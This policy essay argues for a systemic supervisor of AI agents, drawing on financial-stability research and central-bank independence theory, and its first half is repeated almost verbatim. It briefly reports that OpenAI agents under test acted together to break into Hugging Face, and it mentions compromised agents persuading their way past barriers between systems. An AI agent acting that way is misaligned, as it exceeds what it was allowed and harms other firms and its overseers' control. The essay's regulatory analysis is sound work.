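# Independence, Accountability and Funding of a Systemic Supervisor for AI Agents

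## What a systemic supervisor of AI agents would do, and what could stop it from acting

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, software or other agents. Firms already use agents to answer customers, make payments and change computer code. Agents that are each fairly safe on their own may still take part in a failure that spreads through many of them. A systemic supervisor is a public body that watches for failures spreading across a whole system and can order firms to reduce them. Finance has had such bodies since the 2008 crisis, but AI has none so far. The founders of one for AI would have to decide who could dismiss its heads, give it instructions and fund it, and those choices would affect whether it acted against a rich and powerful AI firm.

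### How many agents can fail together

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop to observe, plan and act, often with little or late human review. The two, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, stress that a wrong forecast does no harm until somebody uses it, whereas a wrong action has already happened.

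A hundred grocers in one city might each use an AI agent to order milk, with every agent running on the same company's model. If the model misread a news item about a dairy strike abroad one morning, every shop could order five times its usual amount. Agents for grocers in the next city, which run on a different model, could treat the jump in wholesale orders as a sign of shortage and order more too. The wholesaler's agent might then ration deliveries, while a payment company's agent wrongly flagged the unusual orders as fraud and froze accounts. By lunchtime, there could be a milk shortage even though production had not fallen.

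The hundred shops failed through a shared model. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of a bad order on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one shop goes wrong each day, and the chance that ten or more go wrong together is below one in ten million. If every fault comes from the one model, the average is still one shop a day, but all hundred go wrong together on one day in a hundred. Adding shops does not reduce this risk. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version: when a population of agents shares a model, its average loss on the worst days cannot fall below a fixed level, however many agents join.

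The second city failed because its agents copied one another. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025), expect the same in financial markets. AI systems watch one another's trades, and when one reacts to a sign of stress, the others take its move as confirmation. A crisis that used to take days or weeks could run its course in minutes or hours. Nagaraj and Lee show that using a variety of models, the standard remedy for a shared fault, doesn't solve this problem, because agents that defer to one another more under stress will move together even if they have no model in common.

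The wholesaler and the payment company failed because they depended on the shops. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (the EU body that watches the financial system as a whole), gives a larger example, in which an AI failure in a power grid or telecom network could paralyse digital payments and so become a financial crisis. Roughly, a fault keeps spreading through such a chain if each failed agent brings down more than one other on average, and otherwise dies out. Walls between groups of agents lower that number. But agents also talk to one another in ordinary language, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that a compromised agent can persuade its way past a wall that would have stopped its code.

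Most of this is theory. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and have not fitted them to any real deployment. Their strongest result is that only limits set beforehand, not monitoring, can remove the irreversible part of the danger. This assumes that review cannot catch an irreversible action in time. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test did act together to break into another company, Hugging Face. It is the best known of several such break-ins that Mayger (2026) mentions in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*.

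### The supervisor's powers, and who holds them now

Ordinary supervision checks one firm at a time, while macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system stable. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) consider macroprudential supervision much harder because crises are rare, each differs from the last, and the authorities learn only afterwards which data mattered.

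For the grocers, the supervisor would first collect data on which shops use which model and how much their agents react to one another. If it saw a growing risk, it would publish a warning. It could set a rule for everyone, such as a cap on how far an order may exceed last week's. It could also order the model's maker to restrict its ordering agents, or to suspend them until the firm had repaired the fault.

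A systemic supervisor would need to watch some firms more closely than others. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes scoring the systems that AI labs use internally by multiplying a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model acts and one for how many users and systems it reaches. A powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero, and its score rises when someone connects it to other systems. Mehta also proposes that the authorities designate certain labs, which means formally placing each named firm under stricter supervision because its failure could harm the system.

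As of December 2026, no body in the EU, the United States, Britain or Australia appears to hold all of these powers over AI agents. The European Commission comes closest. Since 2 August it has been able to demand access to frontier models, the most advanced ones, though the unit that evaluates them had only 36 staff at the time of *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Its powers are aimed mainly at the makers of individual models, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far those powers extend once AI systems cross from a test into the real world.

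European finance has a systemic body, but it issues warnings and leaves instructions to other authorities. Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026) reports that the European Systemic Risk Board issued a formal warning about frontier models and cyberattacks on 25 June, and that on 7 July the European Central Bank wrote to the heads of the largest banks and required a plan from each by the end of October. The companies that build the models did not have to respond because, as Cecchetti and colleagues observe, they are outside the reach of financial supervisors. Britain may close a little of this gap. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), it will probably designate major AI providers as critical suppliers to finance by the end of the year, which would bring them partly under financial rules.

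Mehta notes that in the United States, neither the export-control bureau nor the federal centre that tests AI models can compel incident reports or enforce anything about them. Australia announced a regulator with penalties on 10 November, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government had published neither a draft law nor a start date. A California state report of 16 November proposes a power to halt a dangerous model immediately, with court review afterwards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the legislature would have to create this power, which the state does not have today.

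A new body may not be needed. In a shorter note on their report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues judge that recalibrating existing tools will probably keep finance resilient, though they say reliance on a few AI providers may need more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* is less hopeful because those tools were designed around human failure, not failures that emerge between agents. Neither answer helps much with grocers, which no central bank supervises.

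### Independence has five parts

Quintyn and Taylor (2004), in *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, wrote a pamphlet for the International Monetary Fund after a decade of banking crises in which politicians had leaned on supervisors. They divide independence into regulatory, supervisory, institutional and budgetary kinds. For a body that may have to confront one large firm, it helps to regroup these into five parts:

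1. Appointment: who chooses the heads, and whether one politician can do it alone. Quintyn and Taylor prefer clear rules that involve two branches of government, and a commission of experts over a single chief.
2. Dismissal: whether the heads can lose their posts over a decision somebody dislikes. For-cause protection is a rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty.
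3. Instructions: whether a minister can tell the body to open a case or drop it. A body has operational independence if elected politicians set its goal and it chooses how to pursue that goal.
4. Rule-making: whether the body can write and change its own rules within the law, or must wait for a legislature or a ministry to do it.
5. Budget: where the money comes from. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to an agency, usually for one year. An industry levy is a compulsory charge on supervised firms that pays for their supervision.

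A supervisor can easily have some kinds of independence and lack others. Suppose the head of an AI supervisor serves a seven-year term, can be removed only for cause, takes no instructions and writes her own rules, but depends on an annual appropriation. In March she suspends a popular company's agents, and in the autumn the legislature halves her budget. She keeps her office and all her legal powers, but loses the engineers who could tell her whether the next company's agents are safe. A body can also have plenty of money but a chair who answers to the president, like the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs.

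Quintyn and Taylor warn that levies can make a supervisor dependent on the industry, and that the income shrinks in a crisis, when firms are least able to pay. They want the supervisor and the government to set the levy together and the supervisor to build up reserves.

### Accountability

Accountability means that a supervisor must explain its decisions and that legislators, courts or voters have ways to correct them. Quintyn and Taylor argue that this is compatible with independence, because a supervisor can decide without interference and still answer for its decisions afterwards in published reasons, before a legislative committee, in its accounts and in court. They also argue that accountability matters more as independence increases, since a supervisor that revokes a licence uses the force of the state against private citizens. An independent central bank does not use such force when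 it sets interest rates to hold down inflation.

I think they are right about reasons, reports and court review, which leave the decision where it was.

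## What a systemic supervisor of AI agents would do, and what could stop it from acting

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, software or other agents. Firms already use agents for work such as answering customers, making payments and changing code. Each agent may be fairly safe on its own and still contribute to a failure that spreads through many agents. A systemic supervisor is a public body that watches for failures spreading across a whole system and can order firms to reduce them. Finance has had such bodies since the crisis of 2008, but AI has no equivalent yet. Anyone who wants to create one has to decide who could dismiss its heads, who could give it instructions and who would fund it, and those choices affect whether it would ever act against a powerful AI firm.

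### How many agents can fail together

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop to observe, plan and act, often with little or late human review. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They stress that an agent's mistake takes effect when it acts, whereas a wrong forecast does no harm until somebody uses it.

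Suppose a hundred grocers in one city use AI agents to order milk, and all the agents run on the same company's model. One morning the model misreads a news item about a dairy strike abroad, and every shop's agent orders five times the usual amount. Grocers in the next city use a different model, but their agents detect the jump in wholesale orders, treat it as a sign of shortage and order more too. The wholesaler's agent then rations deliveries, and a payment company's agent mistakes the unusual orders for fraud and freezes accounts. By lunchtime there is a milk shortage, even though farms are producing as much milk as before.

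The hundred shops failed through a shared model. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of a bad order on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one shop goes wrong each day, and the chance that ten or more go wrong on the same day is below one in ten million. If every fault comes from the shared model, the average is still one shop a day, but all hundred go wrong together on one day in a hundred. Adding shops does not reduce this risk. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that when a population of agents shares a model, its average loss on the worst days cannot fall below a fixed level, however many agents join.

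The second city failed because its agents copied one another. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025), expect the same in financial markets, where AI systems watch one another's trades. When one system trades on a sign of stress, the others will treat the trade as confirmation. A crisis that used to take days or weeks could then run its course in minutes or hours. Nagaraj and Lee show that using different models, the standard remedy for a shared fault, doesn't solve this problem, because agents that defer to one another more under stress will move together anyway.

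The wholesaler and the payment company failed because they depended on the shops. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole, describes a larger example in which an AI failure in a power grid or telecom network could paralyse digital payments and so become a financial crisis. Roughly, a fault keeps spreading through such a chain if each failed agent brings down more than one other on average, and otherwise it dies out. Barriers between groups of agents lower that number. But agents also talk to one another in ordinary language, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that a compromised agent can use persuasion to get past a barrier that would have stopped its code.

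Most of this is theory. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and have not fitted them to any real deployment. Their strongest result, that only limits set beforehand, not monitoring, can remove the irreversible part of the danger, assumes that review cannot catch an irreversible action in time. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test did act together to break into another company, Hugging Face. This is the best known of several such break-ins that Mayger (2026) mentions in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*.

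### The supervisor's powers, and who holds them now

Ordinary supervision checks one firm at a time, while macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system stable. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, think macroprudential supervision is harder because crises are rare, each differs from the last, and the authorities learn only afterwards which data mattered.

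For the grocers, the supervisor would first collect data on which shops use which model and how much their agents react to one another. If it saw a growing risk, it would publish a warning. It could set a rule for everyone, such as a cap on how far an order may exceed last week's. It could also order the model's maker to restrict its ordering agents or suspend them until it had fixed the fault.

Some firms would need closer supervision than others. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes scoring the systems that AI labs use internally by multiplying a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model acts and one for how many users and systems it reaches. A powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero, and its score rises when someone connects it to other systems. Mehta would also have the authorities designate certain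 labs, which means formally placing them under stricter supervision because their failure could harm the system as a whole.

As of December 2026, no body in the EU, the United States, Britain or Australia appears to hold all of these powers over AI agents. The European Commission comes closest. Since 2 August it has been able to demand access to frontier models, the most advanced ones, though the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when Stan (2026) reported on it in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its powers mainly concern the makers of individual models. Legal experts also doubt how far those powers extend once AI systems cross from a test into the real world (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

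Europe's systemic body for finance, the European Systemic Risk Board, issues warnings but leaves instructions to other authorities. Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026) reports that on 25 June the board issued a formal warning about frontier models and cyberattacks, and that on 7 July the European Central Bank wrote to the heads of the largest banks and required a plan from each by the end of October. The companies that build the models did not have to respond because, as Cecchetti and colleagues observe, they are outside financial supervisors' reach. Britain may close a little of this gap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that it will designate major AI providers as critical suppliers to finance by the end of the year, which would bring them partly under financial rules.

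Mehta notes that neither the US export-control bureau nor the federal centre that tests AI models has a mandate to compel incident reports. Australia announced a regulator backed by penalties on 10 November, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) records that the government had published neither a draft law nor a starting date. A California state report of 16 November proposes letting the state halt a dangerous model immediately, subject to court review. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the state does not have this power today and that the legislature would have to create it.

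A new supervisor may not be necessary. In a shorter note on their report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues judge that recalibrating existing tools will probably keep finance resilient, though reliance on a few AI providers may call for more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* is less optimistic, because regulators designed those tools for human failures, not for failures that emerge between agents. Neither answer does much for grocery retail, which no central bank supervises.

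### Independence has five parts

Quintyn and Taylor (2004), in *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, wrote a pamphlet for the International Monetary Fund after a decade of banking crises in which politicians had leaned on supervisors. They divide independence into regulatory, supervisory, institutional and budgetary kinds. For a body that may have to confront one large firm, it helps to regroup these into five parts:

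1. Appointment: who chooses the heads, and whether one politician can do it alone. Quintyn and Taylor prefer clear rules that involve two government bodies, and a commission of experts over a single chief.
2. Dismissal: whether the heads can lose their posts over a decision somebody dislikes. For-cause protection is a rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty.
3. Instructions: whether a minister can tell the body to open a case or drop it. A body has operational independence if elected politicians set its goal and it chooses how to pursue that goal. The US council for financial stability, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, has little of this.
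4. Rule-making: whether the body can write and change its own rules within the law, or must wait for a legislature or a ministry to do it.
5. Budget: where the money comes from. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to an agency, usually for one year. An industry levy is a compulsory charge on supervised firms that pays for their supervision.

A body can easily have some of these and lack the others. For example, the head of an AI supervisor might serve a seven-year term, be removable only for cause, take no instructions and write her own rules, but depend on an annual appropriation. If she suspended a popular company's agents in March, the legislature could halve her budget that autumn. She would keep her post and all her legal powers, but lose the engineers who could tell her whether the next company's agents are safe.

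Quintyn and Taylor warn that levies can make a supervisor dependent on the industry, and that levy income shrinks in a crisis, when firms find it hardest to pay. They want the agency and the government to set the levy together, and the agency to build up reserves.

### Accountability

Accountability means a duty to explain decisions, together with ways for legislators, courts or voters to correct them. Quintyn and Taylor argue that it is compatible with independence. A supervisor can decide without interference and still have to answer for its decisions afterwards, in published reasons, before a legislative committee, in its accounts and in court. They think accountability matters more as independence grows, particularly for a supervisor that can revoke a licence and so uses the force of the state against private citizens. Many countries shield central banks from politicians who might accept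 later inflation in return for growth before an election, but setting interest rates gives a central bank no such power over citizens.

This is convincing for duties to give reasons, report and submit to court review, which leave the first decision with the supervisor. It is less convincing for funding, because a legislature can use its annual budget vote either to correct a bad supervisor or to punish a good one, and outsiders can't always tell which it is doing.

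### Industry capture and political capture

Industry capture occurs when a supervisor bends its decisions to serve the firms it supervises. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, and Stigler lists four things they seek from it: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products (such as those butter makers want against margarine) and help with fixing prices. They often prefer barriers to cash subsidies, because new rivals would take a share of the subsidies.

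Voters may not stop this. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, and he was sure a direct and informed vote would reject them. But holding a vote on every such question would be far too expensive, so citizens give their representatives wide discretion and pay little attention to quotas. Meanwhile, a small group of producers with a lot at stake can organise easily, a point that ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson.

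Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the road. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway hauls were long (so trucks competed less) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. A legislator acting only in the public interest would also consider the quality of the roads, so the test shows that interest groups had influence but not that they controlled the regulator. A later essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims".

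His cases are about prices and entry, and a safety supervisor would probably face a milder problem. A large AI firm might welcome rules that small rivals can't afford to follow and fight any order against its own agents. It would also know far more about those agents than the supervisor. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that supervisors who rely on commercial AI tools may come to depend on what the industry reports about itself, as happened with complex derivatives before 2007. A self-regulatory organization, a private body that its member firms fund and that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's oversight, starts out even closer to the industry.

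Political capture occurs when those in office bend a supervisor's decisions to their own interests. Quintyn and Taylor cite Indonesia, where supervisors hesitated to act against banks with links to President Suharto's family. When the crisis of 1997 came, his direct instructions reportedly overrode the central bank's procedures for lending to troubled banks. But protecting a supervisor from ministers can leave it more exposed to influence from firms. Quintyn and Taylor regard politics as the greater danger, partly because so many governments had stakes in banks, but that ranking may not hold for AI.

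### Why supervisors wait

Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to act on a problem it knows about, and it can happen even when industry has not captured the supervisor. Nier (2025), in *Macroprudential Communication*, explains that the costs of macroprudential action come immediately and the benefits come later, which creates a bias towards inaction that politics makes worse. If the supervisor suspends the grocers' ordering agents, shelves are half empty that afternoon, the company's lawyers call, and everybody knows who signed the order. If the order prevents a milk shortage, the public never sees the shortage and nobody thanks the supervisor.

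Fear of blame can make a supervisor wait too long to act. Suppose an order would cost the public C and prevent a disaster that has probability p and would cost L. The public gains if p × L is greater than C, so if C is 10 and L is 1,000, she should act once the probability passes 1%. But suppose she weighs the blame she would bear, which is a share a of the blame for the order and a smaller share b of the blame for a disaster, since the disaster may come after she has left and many other people would also have failed to stop it. She then acts only if p × b × L is greater than a × C. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, she waits until the probability passes 5%.

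The numbers are invented, but the conditions that make b small are common. According to data cited by Danielsson and Uthemann, a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis one year in 43, so a supervisor can be cautious about acting for a whole career without facing consequences. They also explain that some of this caution is sound, because a system this complex produces many warning signs, most of them false, and acting on all of them would stifle useful activity. If a supervisor gives an order and no disaster follows, people can't tell from the outcome whether the order prevented one or was unnecessary.

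The supervisor stands to lose more by issuing an order (a) if a minister can instruct her or dismiss her the next day, if a legislature sets her budget every year, or if firms can bargain down the levy that funds her. Secure terms and secure funding reduce a. They have little effect on b, what she stands to lose if she fails to act and a disaster follows, because b depends on accountability. If she has to put on record the warnings she received and her reasons for not acting on them, she can be held to account after a disaster.

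## Central banks: the case for independence and how far it reaches

Economists have studied the effects of secure terms and secure funding most closely in central banks. Since about 1990, many governments have given their central banks operational independence. The main argument for this is about why governments break promises, and it holds even if the government wants exactly what the public wants and everybody understands the economy.

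### Why a promise of low inflation fails

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the current situation can end up worse off than one that has committed to a rule in advance. Their main example was inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, solved that case for a simple cost function. The version below uses output where Barro and Gordon used unemployment.

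Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. If everybody had seen the price rise coming, wages would already allow for it and nothing would change. So only a surprise moves output:

y = a(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, y is output above its normal level (all in percent), and a is the extra output from one point of surprise inflation.

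The policymaker would like zero inflation and output k points above normal. She tries to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

The number λ measures how much she cares about output compared with inflation. Her output target is over-ambitious because output returns to normal once people stop being surprised. But Barro and Gordon point out that taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society, so the normal level is too low and she has a reason to want more.

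1. By the time she sets inflation, firms and workers have signed their contracts, so she takes πᵉ as fixed. A little more inflation adds to her loss at the rate 2π and, by raising output, reduces it at the rate 2λa(k − y). She raises inflation until the two are equal, which gives π = λa(k − y).
2. The public knows this and forecasts what she will do. If the forecast is right there is no surprise, so π = πᵉ and y = 0.
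3. Putting y = 0 into the first result gives π = λak.

With λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 2, inflation settles at 1 point. If people expected zero inflation, she would choose 0.67. If they expected 0.67, she would choose 0.89, and so on upwards. Her choice matches their expectation only at 1.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps a binding promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
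| She promises zero and springs a surprise | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| She cannot bind herself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The surprise has the lowest loss, but it can't work year after year because people would come to expect it. A policymaker who keeps the option of a surprise therefore gets the outcome in the last row, with a point of inflation and no extra output.

Reputation can partly substitute for a binding rule. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), the public trusts the policymaker until she creates surprise inflation, and then expects high inflation for one period. With the numbers in the table, she gains 0.67 this year from a surprise and loses 1 next year, so she keeps her promise unless she discounts next year by more than a third. A minister facing an election in the spring may well discount that heavily. With Barro and Gordon's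 own cost function, the gain and the penalty are equal, so any discounting leads her to break a promise of zero inflation. The best promise she can keep is then an inflation rate between zero and the rate in the last row.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a remedy that needs no rule. Society appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. In the example, a banker with a λ of 0.1 lowers inflation to 0.2 points without changing average output. A banker with a λ of zero, however, would handle shocks badly. Suppose a jump in oil prices takes 3 points off output. A banker who shared society's λ of 0.5 would accept an extra point of inflation to limit the fall to 2 points. With a λ of 0.1, output falls by 2.7 points, and with a λ of zero it falls by the full 3. Rogoff therefore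 wants the weight on inflation to be "large, but finite".

The remedy fails if a minister can instruct the banker, or dismiss her when unemployment rises, because the public would then base its forecast on the minister's λ and inflation would go back to 1. So the argument supports independence from instructions and dismissal in particular. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying their Nobel prize, traces the central-bank reforms of New Zealand, Sweden and Britain to this research.

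### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries. Those with more independent central banks tended to have lower and more stable inflation, but independence made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. In the 1970s prices rose by about 5% a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks usually top the rankings of independence, and by more than 12% a year in Britain and Italy.

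The evidence linking independence to low inflation is weaker than it looks. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 survey for the US Congress, notes that Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not control for other possible causes of inflation. Jeffrey Fuhrer repeated their comparison in 1997 and found that independence accounted for about 8% of the variation. Once he allowed for other economic conditions, the link was no longer statistically significant. In the same year, however, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found a large effect in 18 high-income countries, using only data from after 1972, when most exchange rates floated.

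In most of the studies the survey covers, the link between independence and low inflation comes mainly from limits on the central bank's lending to the government. When a government can't make its central bank print money to cover a deficit, inflation stays lower. Rules on appointing and dismissing governors add little, and an early study by Robin Bade and Michael Parkin found no link between inflation and who controls the central bank's own budget. A supervisor of AI agents doesn't lend money, so the best-supported provision has no equivalent for it. The weak results for the other provisions don't prove that they are useless, because rich countries seldom dismiss a governor early, which leaves little variation for a regression to pick up.

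Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argues that both independence and low inflation come from a financial sector that opposes inflation and has the political strength to defend a central bank that fights it, even when interest rates hurt. Without that support, he expects a new law on independence to have little effect in the long run, because central bankers know that politicians can take the independence back. He finds that differences in this financial opposition to inflation explain both independence and inflation across countries between 1950 and 1989. He also disputes the claim that independence lowers inflation without economic harm, since bringing inflation down seems to raise unemployment more, not less, where the central bank is more independent.

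Politicians can also adapt to independence reforms. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues collected biographies, press coverage and expert opinions on central bank governors. They find that appointments became more political after major reforms meant to shield governors from politics, and that political appointments are associated with worse inflation and less financial stability. If a president can no longer dismiss the governor, the choice of governor matters more to him.

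I still give the theory some weight, because it predicts a specific failure that many countries suffered in the 1970s. But founders of a new body can't tell from the data how much a fixed term or a protected budget would help.

### What carries over to supervision

The temptation carries over well to supervision. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound, alongside monetary policy as a case of the same problem. Kydland and Prescott gave an example that is closer to supervision than inflation is. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will not build dams there. Once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the dams. People expect this, so they build houses there despite the announcement.

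In the example of the grocers' ordering agents, the supervisor announces that it will suspend any agent that has no cap on the size of its orders. The cap would cost the company 3 units of money, and without it the expected harm to the public is 10. While only a few shops use the agent, suspending it costs 1, so the threat is believable. Once half the country's grocers depend on it, suspending it costs 20, which is more than the expected harm, so the supervisor will leave it running. The company can predict this, so it skips the cap and signs up shops as fast as it can. As with inflation, the supervisor made the best choice available at the time, but the public bears an expected harm of 10 that a cap costing 3 would have prevented.

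A long boom makes this worse, because the agents save shops money, nothing has gone wrong for years, and more businesses depend on them every month. One answer is to write the limits before anyone depends on the agents. Another is a legal delay between changing a policy and putting it into effect, in which Kydland and Prescott saw some benefit. For a supervisor of AI agents, the delay should apply only to loosening. If a weaker cap took effect a year after the decision, a minister would gain little from demanding one before an election. Tightening would have to take effect immediately, since a failure can spread among agents in minutes.

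Rogoff's remedy also applies here, and it helps with a problem that secure terms can't fix. The cautious official in the previous section waited until a disaster was 5% likely, but the public would have wanted her to act at 1%. If the government appointed someone who minded disasters five times as much as the public does, that person would act at 1%. Someone who minded them much more than that would suspend agents on every rumour, like the central banker who ignores unemployment.

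A systemic supervisor for AI agents would have no single measurable target like a central bank's. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and statisticians publish the rate every month, so anyone can check the Bank's performance. If inflation strays more than a point from the target, the governor must write an open letter explaining why. For the supervisor, ten years without a major incident could reflect good supervision, luck, or so much caution that useful agents never reached the market. It would need independence as much as a central bank does, but voters would find it much harder to tell whether it was using that independence well.

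Legislators could set a standard for resilience as a partial solution. They might require, for example, that a fault in any one model not keep more than a tenth of a city's shops from restocking for more than a day. The supervisor could test this in drills, by switching off a model in a simulation and publishing the result, much as central banks publish stress tests of commercial banks. This would be a weaker check than the monthly inflation figure, because a drill covers only the failures that somebody thought of.

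Posen's point about political support is the most worrying one for an AI supervisor. Commercial banks have a reason to defend a central bank that fights inflation, but he expects that support to weaken where the central bank also supervises them, because they then lobby to limit its powers. A body that only supervises has no other, more popular role to win it support. An AI supervisor's natural allies would be the insurers, banks and hospitals that lose money when agents fail, and they are less organised on this question than the AI firms.

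### Tucker's conditions for handing power to unelected officials

An independent body can work well and still be illegitimate, because officials whom nobody elected are using the power of the state. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes up this problem in *Unelected Power* (2018). He asks when a democracy may put a policy beyond the daily reach of politicians, and his conditions come down to these:

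1. Politicians can state the goal clearly enough for others to check progress.
2. The public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and failure would be very costly for society.
3. Politicians cannot credibly commit themselves to the policy.
4. The agency's tools are likely to work.
5. The agency won't have to make large choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.
6. The legislature is able to oversee it.
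7. The job carries enough public esteem that the people in it will want to do it well.

The third condition is Kydland and Prescott's argument, and the others limit how far it reaches. Inflation does well on most of the conditions, though Posen would question the fifth. Failures among AI agents clearly meet the third because of the flood-plain problem. They meet the first only if legislators write something like the resilience standard above, as Tucker wants elected politicians to do for finance. Whether they meet the second is doubtful, because people have disliked inflation for generations but have had only a few years to form a view of AI agents. On the fourth, the case for setting limits beforehand is still mostly theoretical.

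Whether the supervisor meets the fifth condition depends on the measure it imposes. Capping order sizes for every grocery agent moves little money from one group to another. But suspending a model that shops, clinics and schools all use, and deciding which of them gets it back first, means choosing whose needs matter most. Tucker would leave such choices to elected politicians, and he wants the law to state in advance who decides in an emergency that goes beyond the agency's powers. Applied to AI agents, his conditions support a narrow body with a defined job, but not an independent regulator with a general mandate to make AI go well.

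The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in June 2026. It ruled that governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can still be removed only for cause, but Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* explains that its reasoning was based on monetary policy and leaves some doubt about how it applies to any new regulatory powers.

### The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee

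Britain has tried to give a macroprudential body much of a central bank's independence. Parliament made the Financial Policy Committee a statutory body in 2013. It has thirteen members: the governor of the Bank of England, four deputy governors, the Bank's executive director for financial stability, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (the conduct regulator), five outsiders and a non-voting Treasury official. The government chooses, directly or indirectly, eleven of the twelve voting members. The law protects them after appointment. The outsiders serve fixed three-year terms, and the Bank can remove one only with the consent of the Chancellor (the finance minister) and for stated reasons such as long absence or unfitness for the job.

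The Chancellor cannot tell the committee to take a particular decision. At least once a year, the Treasury sends it a remit, a letter that sets out the government's economic policy and recommends matters for the committee to consider. The committee must reply and give reasons for any recommendation it declines to follow. It is therefore not fully independent, but there is a written record of any pressure on it.

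The committee's strongest power is to give binding directions to the two regulators that supervise individual firms. These directions can cover capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, how much banks borrow relative to their size, and how large a mortgage may be relative to the value of the house or the borrower's income. The Treasury writes this list and Parliament approves it, so the committee can't add a tool by itself. It can make public recommendations on almost anything else. It also sets a capital buffer that banks build up in good times and may run down in bad ones. Banks normally get a year's notice of an increase, but a cut applies immediately.

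That timing is the reverse of what a supervisor of AI agents would need. In a banking crisis the committee wants to loosen quickly so that banks keep lending, but in a failure among agents somebody has to stop them quickly. A larger difference is that the committee can direct all firms or a class of firms, but not a single named one. Orders against one bank come from the regulators below it. This keeps a committee full of central bankers out of individual cases, so we can learn little from its independence about how such a body would behave in a dispute with one powerful company.

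The committee accounts for its decisions mostly by publishing a record of its quarterly meetings and, twice a year, a financial stability report. Members answer questions before the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons, which also questions new appointees but can't veto them.

The committee has acted early at least once. In June 2014, with house prices climbing, it recommended that lenders limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of their new loans. The Bank did not expect the limit to restrict lending straight away, so introducing it caused little disruption, and lenders had adjusted their plans by the time it did. A cap on agents' orders could work the same way if the supervisor set it above current levels while few shops depended on the agents.

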